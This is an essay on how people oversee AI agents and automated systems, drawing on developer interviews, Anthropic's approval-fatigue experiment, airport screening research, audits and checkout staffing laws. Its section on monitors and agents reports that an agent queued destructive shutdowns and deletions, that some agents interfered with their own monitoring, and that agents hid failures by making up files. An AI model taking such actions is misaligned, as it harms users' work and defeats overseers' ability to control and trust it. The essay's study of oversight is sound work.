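A coding agent is an AI system that can plan a change to a program, write the code, run commands and test the result. The developer who gives it a task usually also oversees it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they do this. All 17 used agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more.

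Developers did much of the overseeing before the agent started work. They set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with it and broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately. One developer personally wrote the most important lines of code when the agent's plan kept getting the main point wrong.

Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some only realised it had gone wrong because a task was taking unusually long. Correcting it halfway through often failed, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

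The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. One read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others found it hard to understand code they had not written, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. After asking the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

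Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

Relying on tests is probably the safest of these, because a test checks what the code does, whatever the agent reports. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the agent may have written them too. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects looks the riskiest, because the developer is least able to spot mistakes there. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and concluding that the code "looked legit".

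The interviews cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agent at work. Agents now run for hours or overnight, which makes constant watching even less practical and leaves more to review at the end.

Other developers have similar worries. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a system for supervising agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones.

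### Approving commands unread

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Usage figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give some idea of how common this is.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reads every request and never makes a mistake will still approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not show that requests go unread. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, which left users nothing to read.

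People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who have used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, during about 9% of steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that they have stopped approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This could well be right, although people who use a product 750 times probably differed from other beginners at the start.

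To measure how much people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for, and rejected the command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

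Combining the testers with auto mode would hardly have improved on auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. When two checkers miss the same commands, the second adds less than its own success rate suggests.

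The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of this drop. But the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case some of them would have done badly from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and people generally rely on machines more in such experiments. Developers protecting their own work might do much better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the automated check.

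### Running several agents at once

Some developers supervise several agents at once. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. He uses auto mode because he does not want to sit there clicking "approve".

If each agent asked for permission 20 times an hour, a developer with one agent would reach the fiftieth request after two and a half hours, and a developer with four agents would reach it in less than 40 minutes. If the number of requests is what wears people out, the second developer would start approving commands carelessly much sooner than the first. If the time spent watching matters more, running four agents would make less difference.

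Anthropic's experiment measured performance within a session and did not compare people running one agent with those running four. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studied how experienced developers supervise agents on a real coding task of their own, but gave them only 40 minutes, which is too short to show the effects of a whole day. The checkout surveys are a reason to expect trouble, since attendants with more machines were less likely to say they could cope, but an agent working overnight does not stand waiting for help as a customer does.

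### Do agents push people out of the loop?

The decline in people's attention is part of a broader argument that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way companies now build and use agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

The argument is that somebody has to judge an agent's actions as it works, because it can do damage before anyone sees the finished result. That person is usually the user, who wants the job done and has far more to read than time allows, so approving requests becomes a habit. Meanwhile, the user does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

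The final step concerns training, where AI companies often use people's approval to decide which behaviour to reinforce. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more plans of that kind, which will make careful review even rarer. A checkout scale, by contrast, does not learn from the alerts an attendant clears. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it. It deserves attention because every round of training could make the problem worse.

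The argument is better supported on attention than on lasting loss of skill. Mitchell's team cites a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, but Margondai and colleagues point out that it had only 54 participants and that other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. Mitchell's team also relies on the developer interview study that Passi co-wrote, which did not test anyone's skills. The colonoscopy studies did measure performance, but their results are mixed.

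Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that people may not read them closely and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. The third is that AI will become so well aligned with human wishes that it will not need oversight. They answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that training AI on the approval of inattentive people may make its alignment worse.

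Anthropic's experiment suggests a stronger reply than any of these, which is that people should not be asked to approve each command. If users catch one dangerous command in seven and software catches six in seven or more, asking users to approve every command gives them a lot of work for little safety. Users also seem to pay more attention when the question deserves it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something else, but they suggest that people read the plans.

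This reply accepts much of what Mitchell and colleagues say about approval fatigue, and they also recommend automated checks where no human judgement is needed. The disagreement is over how much the software can handle. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It does not assess whether the code is correct or the plan sensible. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

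Auto mode also recreates Bainbridge's problem on a small scale. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an unusually difficult series of commands, perhaps after weeks of approving none.

Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

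### Do overseers earn less?

If overseeing a job takes less skill than doing it, it might also pay less. Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines and Amazon's use of reviewers in India, where wages are much lower than in the United States, seem to fit this, but they don't show that oversight itself is badly paid, because a company can move almost any remote job to a cheaper country. It would be fairer to compare the pay for oversight with the pay for other work available to the same people.

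The developers interviewed were already programmers when they began supervising agents, so no separate, lower-paid group of overseers had replaced them. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe a change from craftsman to "developer-manager". The new role could justify higher pay if it demands more judgement, but it could eventually lower pay if employers decide that reviewing code takes less training than writing it.

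Margondai and colleagues conclude that the shift towards oversight is visible in experiments but so far "barely visible in field labor-market data". It would be hard to see there even if it were happening, because payroll records give a person's occupation and pay but not how much of the day they spend reviewing an agent's work. A firm could turn programming into a checking job without changing anyone's job title. Any fall in pay might also appear first among new hires, because employers are often reluctant to cut existing staff's wages.

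The claim that overseers earn less because they oversee AI is still a guess without a good test. Such a test would follow workers as they moved into oversight and compare their pay with that of similar people whose jobs had not changed.

### Supervising customers and supervising decisions

Unlike many overseers of AI, checkout attendants mostly supervise people, who can be embarrassed, reassured or put off stealing by a friendly question. This tactic, known as hyperservicing, would not make a coding agent more careful, and skill at reading a nervous customer is likewise of little use for overseeing AI. Attendants' experience of judging whether an alert is real carries over much better.

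Customers also make mistakes largely independently of one another. If 2% of baskets contain an error, a shop with 1,000 customers a day can expect about 20 errors and will hardly ever get 100. But thousands of people may use the same AI model, and a fault in a new version can appear in all their work at once. An overseer who looks at one case may see nothing unusual, even if the total damage is large. However, the developer can correct the fault for every user at once, which a shop can't do with its customers' mistakes.

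In one respect, a developer using an agent is more like the customer at a self-checkout than the attendant. Mitchell and colleagues complain that AI companies advise users to review the system's output and leave nearly all the checking to them. A customer who scans the shopping does work that the shop once paid for, and a developer who checks an agent's code does quality control that the buyer of an ordinary product would expect from the manufacturer. Unlike the customer, the developer is paid for that time, and the employer may still benefit if the agent saves more work than it creates.

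### Cheap errors and expensive ones

A missed scan usually costs a supermarket very little, so it can let many through without serious harm. The harm from an agent's errors varies much more. A mistake in a prototype may do no harm, and developers can often restore an earlier version of their code. But Anthropic describes one of its agents trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running software, and queuing deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

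Checkout errors are also often easier to see. An attendant who looks in the trolley can find an unscanned bottle, and anyone can agree that it is there. A subtle bug, by contrast, may pass every test and do no harm until an unusual case arises months later. However, a customer who walks away without paying may leave no trace except a gap in the stock count.

Frequent, minor errors also make it easier to find out how well a check works. A shop with 20 errors a day could rescan every basket for a week and get a fair idea of what share its attendants catch. If one in 100,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous and a team runs 1,000 commands a day, a dangerous command will turn up about once every 100 days, and it would take years to collect enough of them to judge the reviewers. Anthropic got an answer quickly only because it inserted the dangerous commands itself.

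### When the system outgrows its overseer

An attendant can nearly always do what the customer is trying to do, but someone who oversees AI may not be able to do the system's work at all. The developer who released code in an unfamiliar language is an example. This goes beyond skill decay, because the reviewer never had the ability.

Checking work is sometimes easier than doing it. A person who could not have written a program may still be able to confirm that it produces the right results, but only if they know what the right results are. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But their agreement is weak evidence if they learned the same error from the same sources.

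AI systems can quickly overtake the people who oversee them. When researchers created a test of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best AI model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models outscored the experts within about a year. A developer's sense of what an agent tends to get wrong may be out of date after the next release, whereas what an attendant learns about checkout scales stays useful because the scales still work much as they did in the 1991 patent application.

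Better AI systems make fewer mistakes, and better automated checks catch more of them, so for some tasks it may be sensible to stop asking a person to approve each step. But people have more trouble staying alert for errors as they become rarer, and the errors that remain are likely to be the ones that neither the software nor its overseer detects.

Customers can get round supervision too, as thieves do when one of them sets off an alert to draw the attendant away. But they cannot normally change how the till records what they do. AI agents can interfere with their own monitoring, and OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had done so. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by making up files. A developer who checks only the agent's summary could not detect this.

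## Ways to design an oversight job, and the evidence for them

An employer cannot stop people's attention from fading, but it can decide how long and how fast they work, whether they see the AI's answer before forming their own, and how it finds out what they miss. Some of the best evidence on these choices comes from airports, where security screeners look for rare, dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage.

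### Limits on time, pace and span

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch before they take a ten-minute break or rotate to another position at the checkpoint. This is meant to prevent the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection performance over time, although the 20-minute figure probably comes from laboratory studies of simpler tasks.

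*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested the limit at an international airport over four months. The study randomly assigned screeners either to keep to the limit or to continue for up to an hour, and measured how many fake threats they caught in the images. The 22 screeners with longer sessions caught 85.5% on average, and the 19 with short sessions caught 85.7%.

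In the longer sessions, screeners working at a low or average pace caught about as many threats late in a session as at the start, but those working fast caught fewer as time went on. The fast screeners also spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a hand search, which Buser and colleagues interpret as saving effort. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found a similar pattern in an earlier airport study. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it stayed level at a slower pace.

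These results suggest that an employer should limit the pace of checking as well as its duration. They are weaker evidence for hour-long sessions, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. In a survey afterwards, the screeners put the ideal length at about 32 minutes. Breaks can also be worthwhile even if they don't improve detection. In the hour-long simulation in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners performed equally well with and without breaks, but those who had breaks felt less distress.

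A screener who rests for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of work spends a third of the shift resting. Rotation avoids most of that lost time if there is other useful work to do. A second queue of similar cases would probably not be much of a rest for someone who reviews an AI system's output.

There is less evidence on span, the number of machines or AI agents each person watches. Checkout attendants with fewer machines were more likely to say they could cope, but nobody seems to have assigned attendants to different numbers of machines and counted what they missed. A company could run such a trial by changing, from week to week, how many AI agents each reviewer watches. It would need to know how many errors there were to find, and the simplest way to do that is to plant some.

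### Seeded errors

At many airports, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. This is called threat image projection. The screener marks the threat or misses it, and then learns that it was fake. In the four-month trial, screeners with longer sessions saw a fake threat about once every 46 images.

Seeded errors like these show what share of real errors a person is likely to catch, which an employer cannot learn from a record of approvals. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a hit rate of 88% at the airport they studied. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

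Regulators elsewhere use the same method. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples without being told the known results. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' activity inside AI companies. The professional testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted dangerous commands were using a coding agent, not doing that review job.

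A test of those reviewers would need to cover the whole process, because people see so little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, of which people review about 50. A planted flaw could get through because the monitors missed it, nobody reviewed the flagged record, or a reviewer saw nothing wrong. Planting flaws only among the 50 reviewed records would test the reviewers but not the two earlier stages.

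The test must also include correct cases, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 errors and 100 correct cases are enough to distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%, but not to detect a small decline from one test to the next. The test's result applies only to the kinds of error planted in it.

### Do seeded errors make people better at finding real ones?

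Seeded errors might also improve detection by making errors less rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 publications on visual search and found that people reported fewer targets when targets were rare. They required stronger evidence before reporting a target, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change consistently. Small studies tended to show larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated, but the direction was very consistent.

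If rarity makes people reluctant to report targets, adding fake ones should make them more willing, but also cause more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found roughly this when they compared two ways of using the same number of readings. In one, two people independently searched each image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person searched each image, and the spare readings were used for extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

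People caught more targets with the extra images but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial but concluded the results did not justify one. The participants were young adults, not radiologists, and they searched for letters or fuzzy discs. In the first experiment, they also took longer over images without a target, 23 seconds compared with 14, so the two methods took different amounts of time even though the number of readings was equal.

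Short bursts of frequent targets look more promising. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier study tested seven approaches, and only the bursts increased the detection of rare targets. Slowing people down and having two people search together both failed. The bursts also raised false alarms, but in later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer, they improved sensitivity.

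Feedback can undo this benefit. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. So it seems better to give feedback on planted errors than to confirm every correct approval.

Planted errors also have to look real. The 51 screeners in Riz à Porta's study rated 34% of fake-threat images as showing a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. A reviewer who learns to recognise fakes can score well while missing real errors. Obviously artificial bugs could let code reviewers do the same.

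Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time, and a planted error could get past review into real use. After a fake threat appears in a bag, airport staff screen that bag again, in case the fake distracted the screener from a real threat. An organisation that plants faults in code or payments must be just as careful to remove them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may find it hard to judge the case independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

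One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such features. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. Some answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

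The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often the 199 participants did so.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing features | 57% | 27% |

Forcing features more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that people with forcing features did slightly worse when the AI was right, answering about 67% correctly compared with 72% for people without them. This loss comes with more independent judgement, and it may be acceptable if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

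Even with forcing, people did much worse than those without AI when the AI was wrong. The three features did not differ significantly, so people who answered before seeing the AI's answer probably had a similar result. They started with the same information as people without AI, so many must have abandoned a correct answer once they saw the AI's wrong one. An organisation could prevent this by sending disagreements to a second person instead of asking the first to reconsider.

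The participants were online workers with little at stake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later test in a more serious setting, where three forcing features failed to reduce bias in 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations are an alternative to forcing features, but in five other studies with 731 participants, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

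Forcing also slows people down and annoys them. Buçinca's participants rated the systems with forcing features as more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective features are often the ones people find frustrating. A reviewer who judges every case from scratch also saves little of the labour the AI was supposed to save. It makes more sense to require this for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would be serious.

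### Regular work without the aid

Judging cases alone also keeps people in practice, and some safety-critical industries are legally required to keep their workers in practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. To fly a given type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days.

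Meeting either minimum doesn't guarantee that a person can take over well from automation. An operator can meet the minimum of 56 hours a quarter by watching a plant that runs normally, which is why the annual test and the simulator matter. A pilot can make the three required takeoffs and landings while leaving most of the flying in between to the autopilot. That pilot would get little practice at navigating without the computer, which Casner's pilots did badly.

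Regulators can also recommend manual practice without checking whether it happens. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. In 2016, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient at manual flying, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually.

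Gan and Gan suggest that rules for people who check AI systems combine three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people need to catch, not on hours worked. This is sensible, because hours are easy to count but are a poor measure of whether someone can still do the job.

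Beginners need a different rule, since they have no skill to maintain yet. Singh and colleagues describe institutions that require people to handle a set number of cases before getting access to AI. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

Nobody has yet shown how much unaided work people who review AI output need to do to keep their skills, and the studies of pilots and doctors do not settle the question. Unaided work is usually slower and may be worse, so a hospital that switches off a helpful AI system to let doctors practise may harm patients. Practising on old cases or simulators avoids this risk. A review of medical education that Gan and Gan cite found that simulation with deliberate practice taught certain skills better than traditional clinical training.

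### Random audits of unflagged cases

In a random audit, reviewers check some of the cases the AI did not flag, to find mistakes it made confidently. When one retailer fully rescanned randomly chosen trolleys, it found far more errors than attendants' partial checks usually find.

Suppose an AI system handles 2,000 insurance claims a day and flags 6% of them, or 120, for a person to check. The insurer also audits 40 claims a day, 2% of the total, picked at random from the 1,880 that the AI did not flag. If 1% of those 1,880 are wrong, about 19 errors get through every day, and the auditors find roughly two a week.

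The audit therefore corrects very few errors itself, but it lets the insurer estimate how many the AI misses. After 20 working days, the auditors have checked 800 claims and can expect to have found about eight errors, which would put the error rate among unflagged claims somewhere between 0.4% and 2%. If reviewers also find 30 real errors a day among the flagged claims, and the audit suggests about 19 more among the unflagged ones, the AI is flagging roughly 30 out of 49 errors, or 61%.

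Audits can also show that a system has got worse, but only slowly. If a software update doubled the error rate, the auditors would find about four errors a week instead of two, and that increase could easily be chance. Even if they found no errors for a month, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%, or seven errors a day.

If one claim in 100,000 contained a disastrous mistake, 40 random audits a day would find one only about every ten years, so seeded errors are a better test for mistakes this rare. The case for random audits rests more on arithmetic like this than on trials, and it assumes the auditor can recognise an error on sight.

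### How many reviewers the insurer needs

Suppose that a flagged claim takes six minutes to review because the AI points to the possible problem, while an audit takes ten because the reviewer starts from nothing. The flagged claims then take 720 minutes a day and the audits 400. Each reviewer works seven hours, or 420 minutes. If the insurer plans for reviewers to spend 70% of that time on claims, each has 294 minutes available:

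(120 × 6 + 40 × 10) / (420 × 0.7) = 3.8

The insurer needs four reviewers. A manager who counted only the flagged claims and assumed people could review them without pausing would divide 720 by 420, get 1.7 and hire two. The table shows how the number of reviewers depends on what the insurer includes in the calculation.

| Work included | Share of time spent on claims | Minutes of work a day | Reviewers needed |
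|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 100% | 720 | 1.7 |
| Flagged claims | 70% | 720 | 2.4 |
| Flagged claims and audits | 70% | 1,120 | 3.8 |
| The same, plus ten seeded claims at six minutes each | 70% | 1,180 | 4.0 |
| The same, but with reviewers judging every claim before seeing the AI's answer, at ten minutes each | 70% | 1,700 | 5.8 |

The 70% is an assumption. The remaining time is for breaks, difficult claims and discussion with colleagues, and it keeps waits short when claims bunch together, as the queueing formula showed for the checkout. It also allows for a sudden rise in flagged claims. If the AI flagged 9% of claims, four reviewers could still do all the work by spending 88% of their time on claims. Two reviewers would have only 840 minutes a day, and the flagged claims alone would take 1,080.

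On a normal day, two reviewers could finish the flagged claims but would have only 120 minutes left for 400 minutes of audits. They would probably drop most of the audits, because no customer is waiting for one. The insurer would then find fewer errors among unflagged claims, so its records would look better than before.

If reviewers do the audits without seeing the AI's decision, each of the four also gets about 100 minutes of unaided practice a day, on real claims and at no extra cost. Mixing audited, flagged and seeded claims in a single unlabelled queue would also stop reviewers from assuming that an audited claim is fine, but they would lose the time the AI's flags save.

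### Applying work design theory

An insurer could hire enough reviewers and still give them a job they have no motivation to do well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had grading experience. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

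Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, which was too little to grade them all properly. They later preferred to concentrate on a subset where a correction would matter most, such as students who had narrowly failed. One participant who set out to prevent students from failing because of an AI mistake had a better experience than the rest of that group.

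Faas and colleagues interpreted the results using SMART, a model from work design theory, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect the people who do it. According to the model, good work has five qualities:

- It is stimulating, with varied problems that call on different skills.
- It allows mastery, because people understand their role and get feedback.
- It gives people autonomy over when and how they work.
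- It is relational, so they have contact with colleagues and with those they help.
- Its demands are tolerable.

From these, they derived 12 points for designers to consider. For example, an interface could mix different types of exercise to vary the work, or put borderline fails in a separate area to show people that their work matters. Two groups removed the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged them to go through every answer. One of these groups also added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors.

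Some of these ideas could make oversight more pleasant but less effective. Several participants wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident in, which would miss its confident mistakes. Others wanted to talk to a friendly, human-like AI, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. Participants also disliked grading each answer themselves, which is close to what judge-first prompts require. Random audits are a compromise, because the reviewer fully judges only a few cases and knows why they matter.

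The workshops generated ideas, but nobody built the interfaces or measured whether they helped people find more errors. The 12 participants were aged 20 to 32 and spent 20 minutes on the task, so the workshops cannot show what it is like to do it for a year. Still, the suggestion that feedback keeps people engaged fits Mackworth's findings on vigilance. Variety is not always an improvement, because narrowing the job can also help, as the scan-only tills in Singapore showed.

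### When review adds nothing

Sometimes the best design is to remove the human reviewer. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues, who analysed many experiments and found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, giving doctors access to an AI model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them badly with what they already knew.

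Reviewers can lower accuracy because they sometimes change correct decisions. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, 1,000 claims contain 20 errors. Reviewers who correct half of these but wrongly change 3% of the other 980 will remove 10 errors and add 29, leaving 39. To avoid increasing the total, they could wrongly change no more than about 1% of the correct decisions. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the limit would be about 0.1%. Reviewers who reduced errors last year may therefore add them after the AI improves, even if their own accuracy hasn't changed.

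The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If each error that reviewers fix would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, fixing 10 and introducing 29 still reduces the total harm. Review can also be worthwhile when reviewers can only pause a decision or pass it to someone else, because a false alarm then causes a delay rather than a wrong decision.

The experiments are limited evidence for removing people. A team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone, so the experiments do not show that people should stop using AI. They also mostly concern ordinary decisions, where average accuracy is a reasonable measure, and are weaker evidence about rare disasters. However, AI systems have improved considerably since then, and Vaccaro's result suggests that it is harder for a person to add anything when the AI is stronger.

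An organisation can find out whether a reviewer helps by comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer on cases with known answers. It may not learn this from daily work. Singh and colleagues describe a model by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which people who supervise an AI system may never discover whether it is better than they are, because of how they check its output. If the comparison shows no benefit, and no law such as the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, the organisation could stop routine review and spend the time on audits, seeded tests and the most serious cases.

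In the insurance example, the reviewers could not take over most of the AI's work if it failed, although keeping people ready to take over is a common defence of routine review. Four reviewers who did nothing else could process 168 claims a day at ten minutes each, about 8% of the 2,000 total. Handling all of them would take 68 people at 70% utilisation. The insurer would therefore delay most claims until the system worked again, and the reviewers would decide which ones could not wait.

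## Laws that require a human to be present

Some laws require a human check, so an organisation may have to keep its reviewers even if it finds they add nothing. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI used in areas such as hiring and lending. In the United States, one state and a few cities have passed laws on how many staff a shop must have at its checkouts.

### Rhode Island

In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to set staffing rules for self-checkout. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses that earn most of their income from groceries. They must have at least one staffed till open for every three self-checkouts in operation, and at least one staffed till must be accessible to people with disabilities. While monitoring self-checkouts, an employee must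 have no other duties, such as running a till.

Shops are exempt from the ratio before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m., and during declared emergencies and severe weather alerts. The rule against other duties has no exemptions.

The ratio limits the number of machines per cashier, but not the number per attendant. A shop with 12 self-checkouts must open four staffed tills, yet one attendant could watch all 12 machines. The law doesn't require the shop to have an attendant, only that any attendant it has does nothing else. The ratio may still reduce attendants' workload indirectly, because more open tills draw customers away from the machines, and a shop with only two cashiers on duty can run no more than six machines.

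This fits the reasons politicians gave for the law, which were mostly about jobs and service. News Radio 920's *Governor Signs Restrictions On Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) quotes Governor Dan McKee on "protecting jobs and strengthening customer service". Valarie Lawson, the Senate president, spoke of customers who wait for an "overtaxed employee", and neither politician mentioned theft in these statements.

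The fines are small. A shop gets a written warning for its first violation. After that, it pays four hours' wages, at the rate of its best-paid hourly clerk, for each day it breaks the law. If that clerk earns $20 an hour, the fine is $80. Leaving one required till closed from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. saves 12 hours' wages, or $240, so the shop would still save money after paying the fine. The law also caps fines at $500 a day, which a shop would reach only if its best-paid clerk earned at least $125 an hour. A shop faces a more serious threat if it is still breaking the law 30 days after receiving notice, because it then also violates the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

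### Long Beach

A 2025 ordinance in Long Beach, California, requires one employee for every three self-checkouts. This is stricter than the limit of four suggested by about half the attendants in Beck's survey, who thought that was the most they could handle. Shops also may not give these employees other tasks that interfere with monitoring, according to California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout* (2025).

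Long Beach's ordinance covers pharmacies and larger food shops. According to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out…*, they must open a staffed till before they switch on any self-checkouts, and limit self-checkout customers to 15 items. Customers can't use the machines for items that require identification or that the shop keeps locked up. Derek Smith of UFCW Local 324, the grocery workers' union that sponsored the ordinance, told LAist that some workers had been overseeing five or six machines, which left customers frustrated and gave thieves an opportunity.

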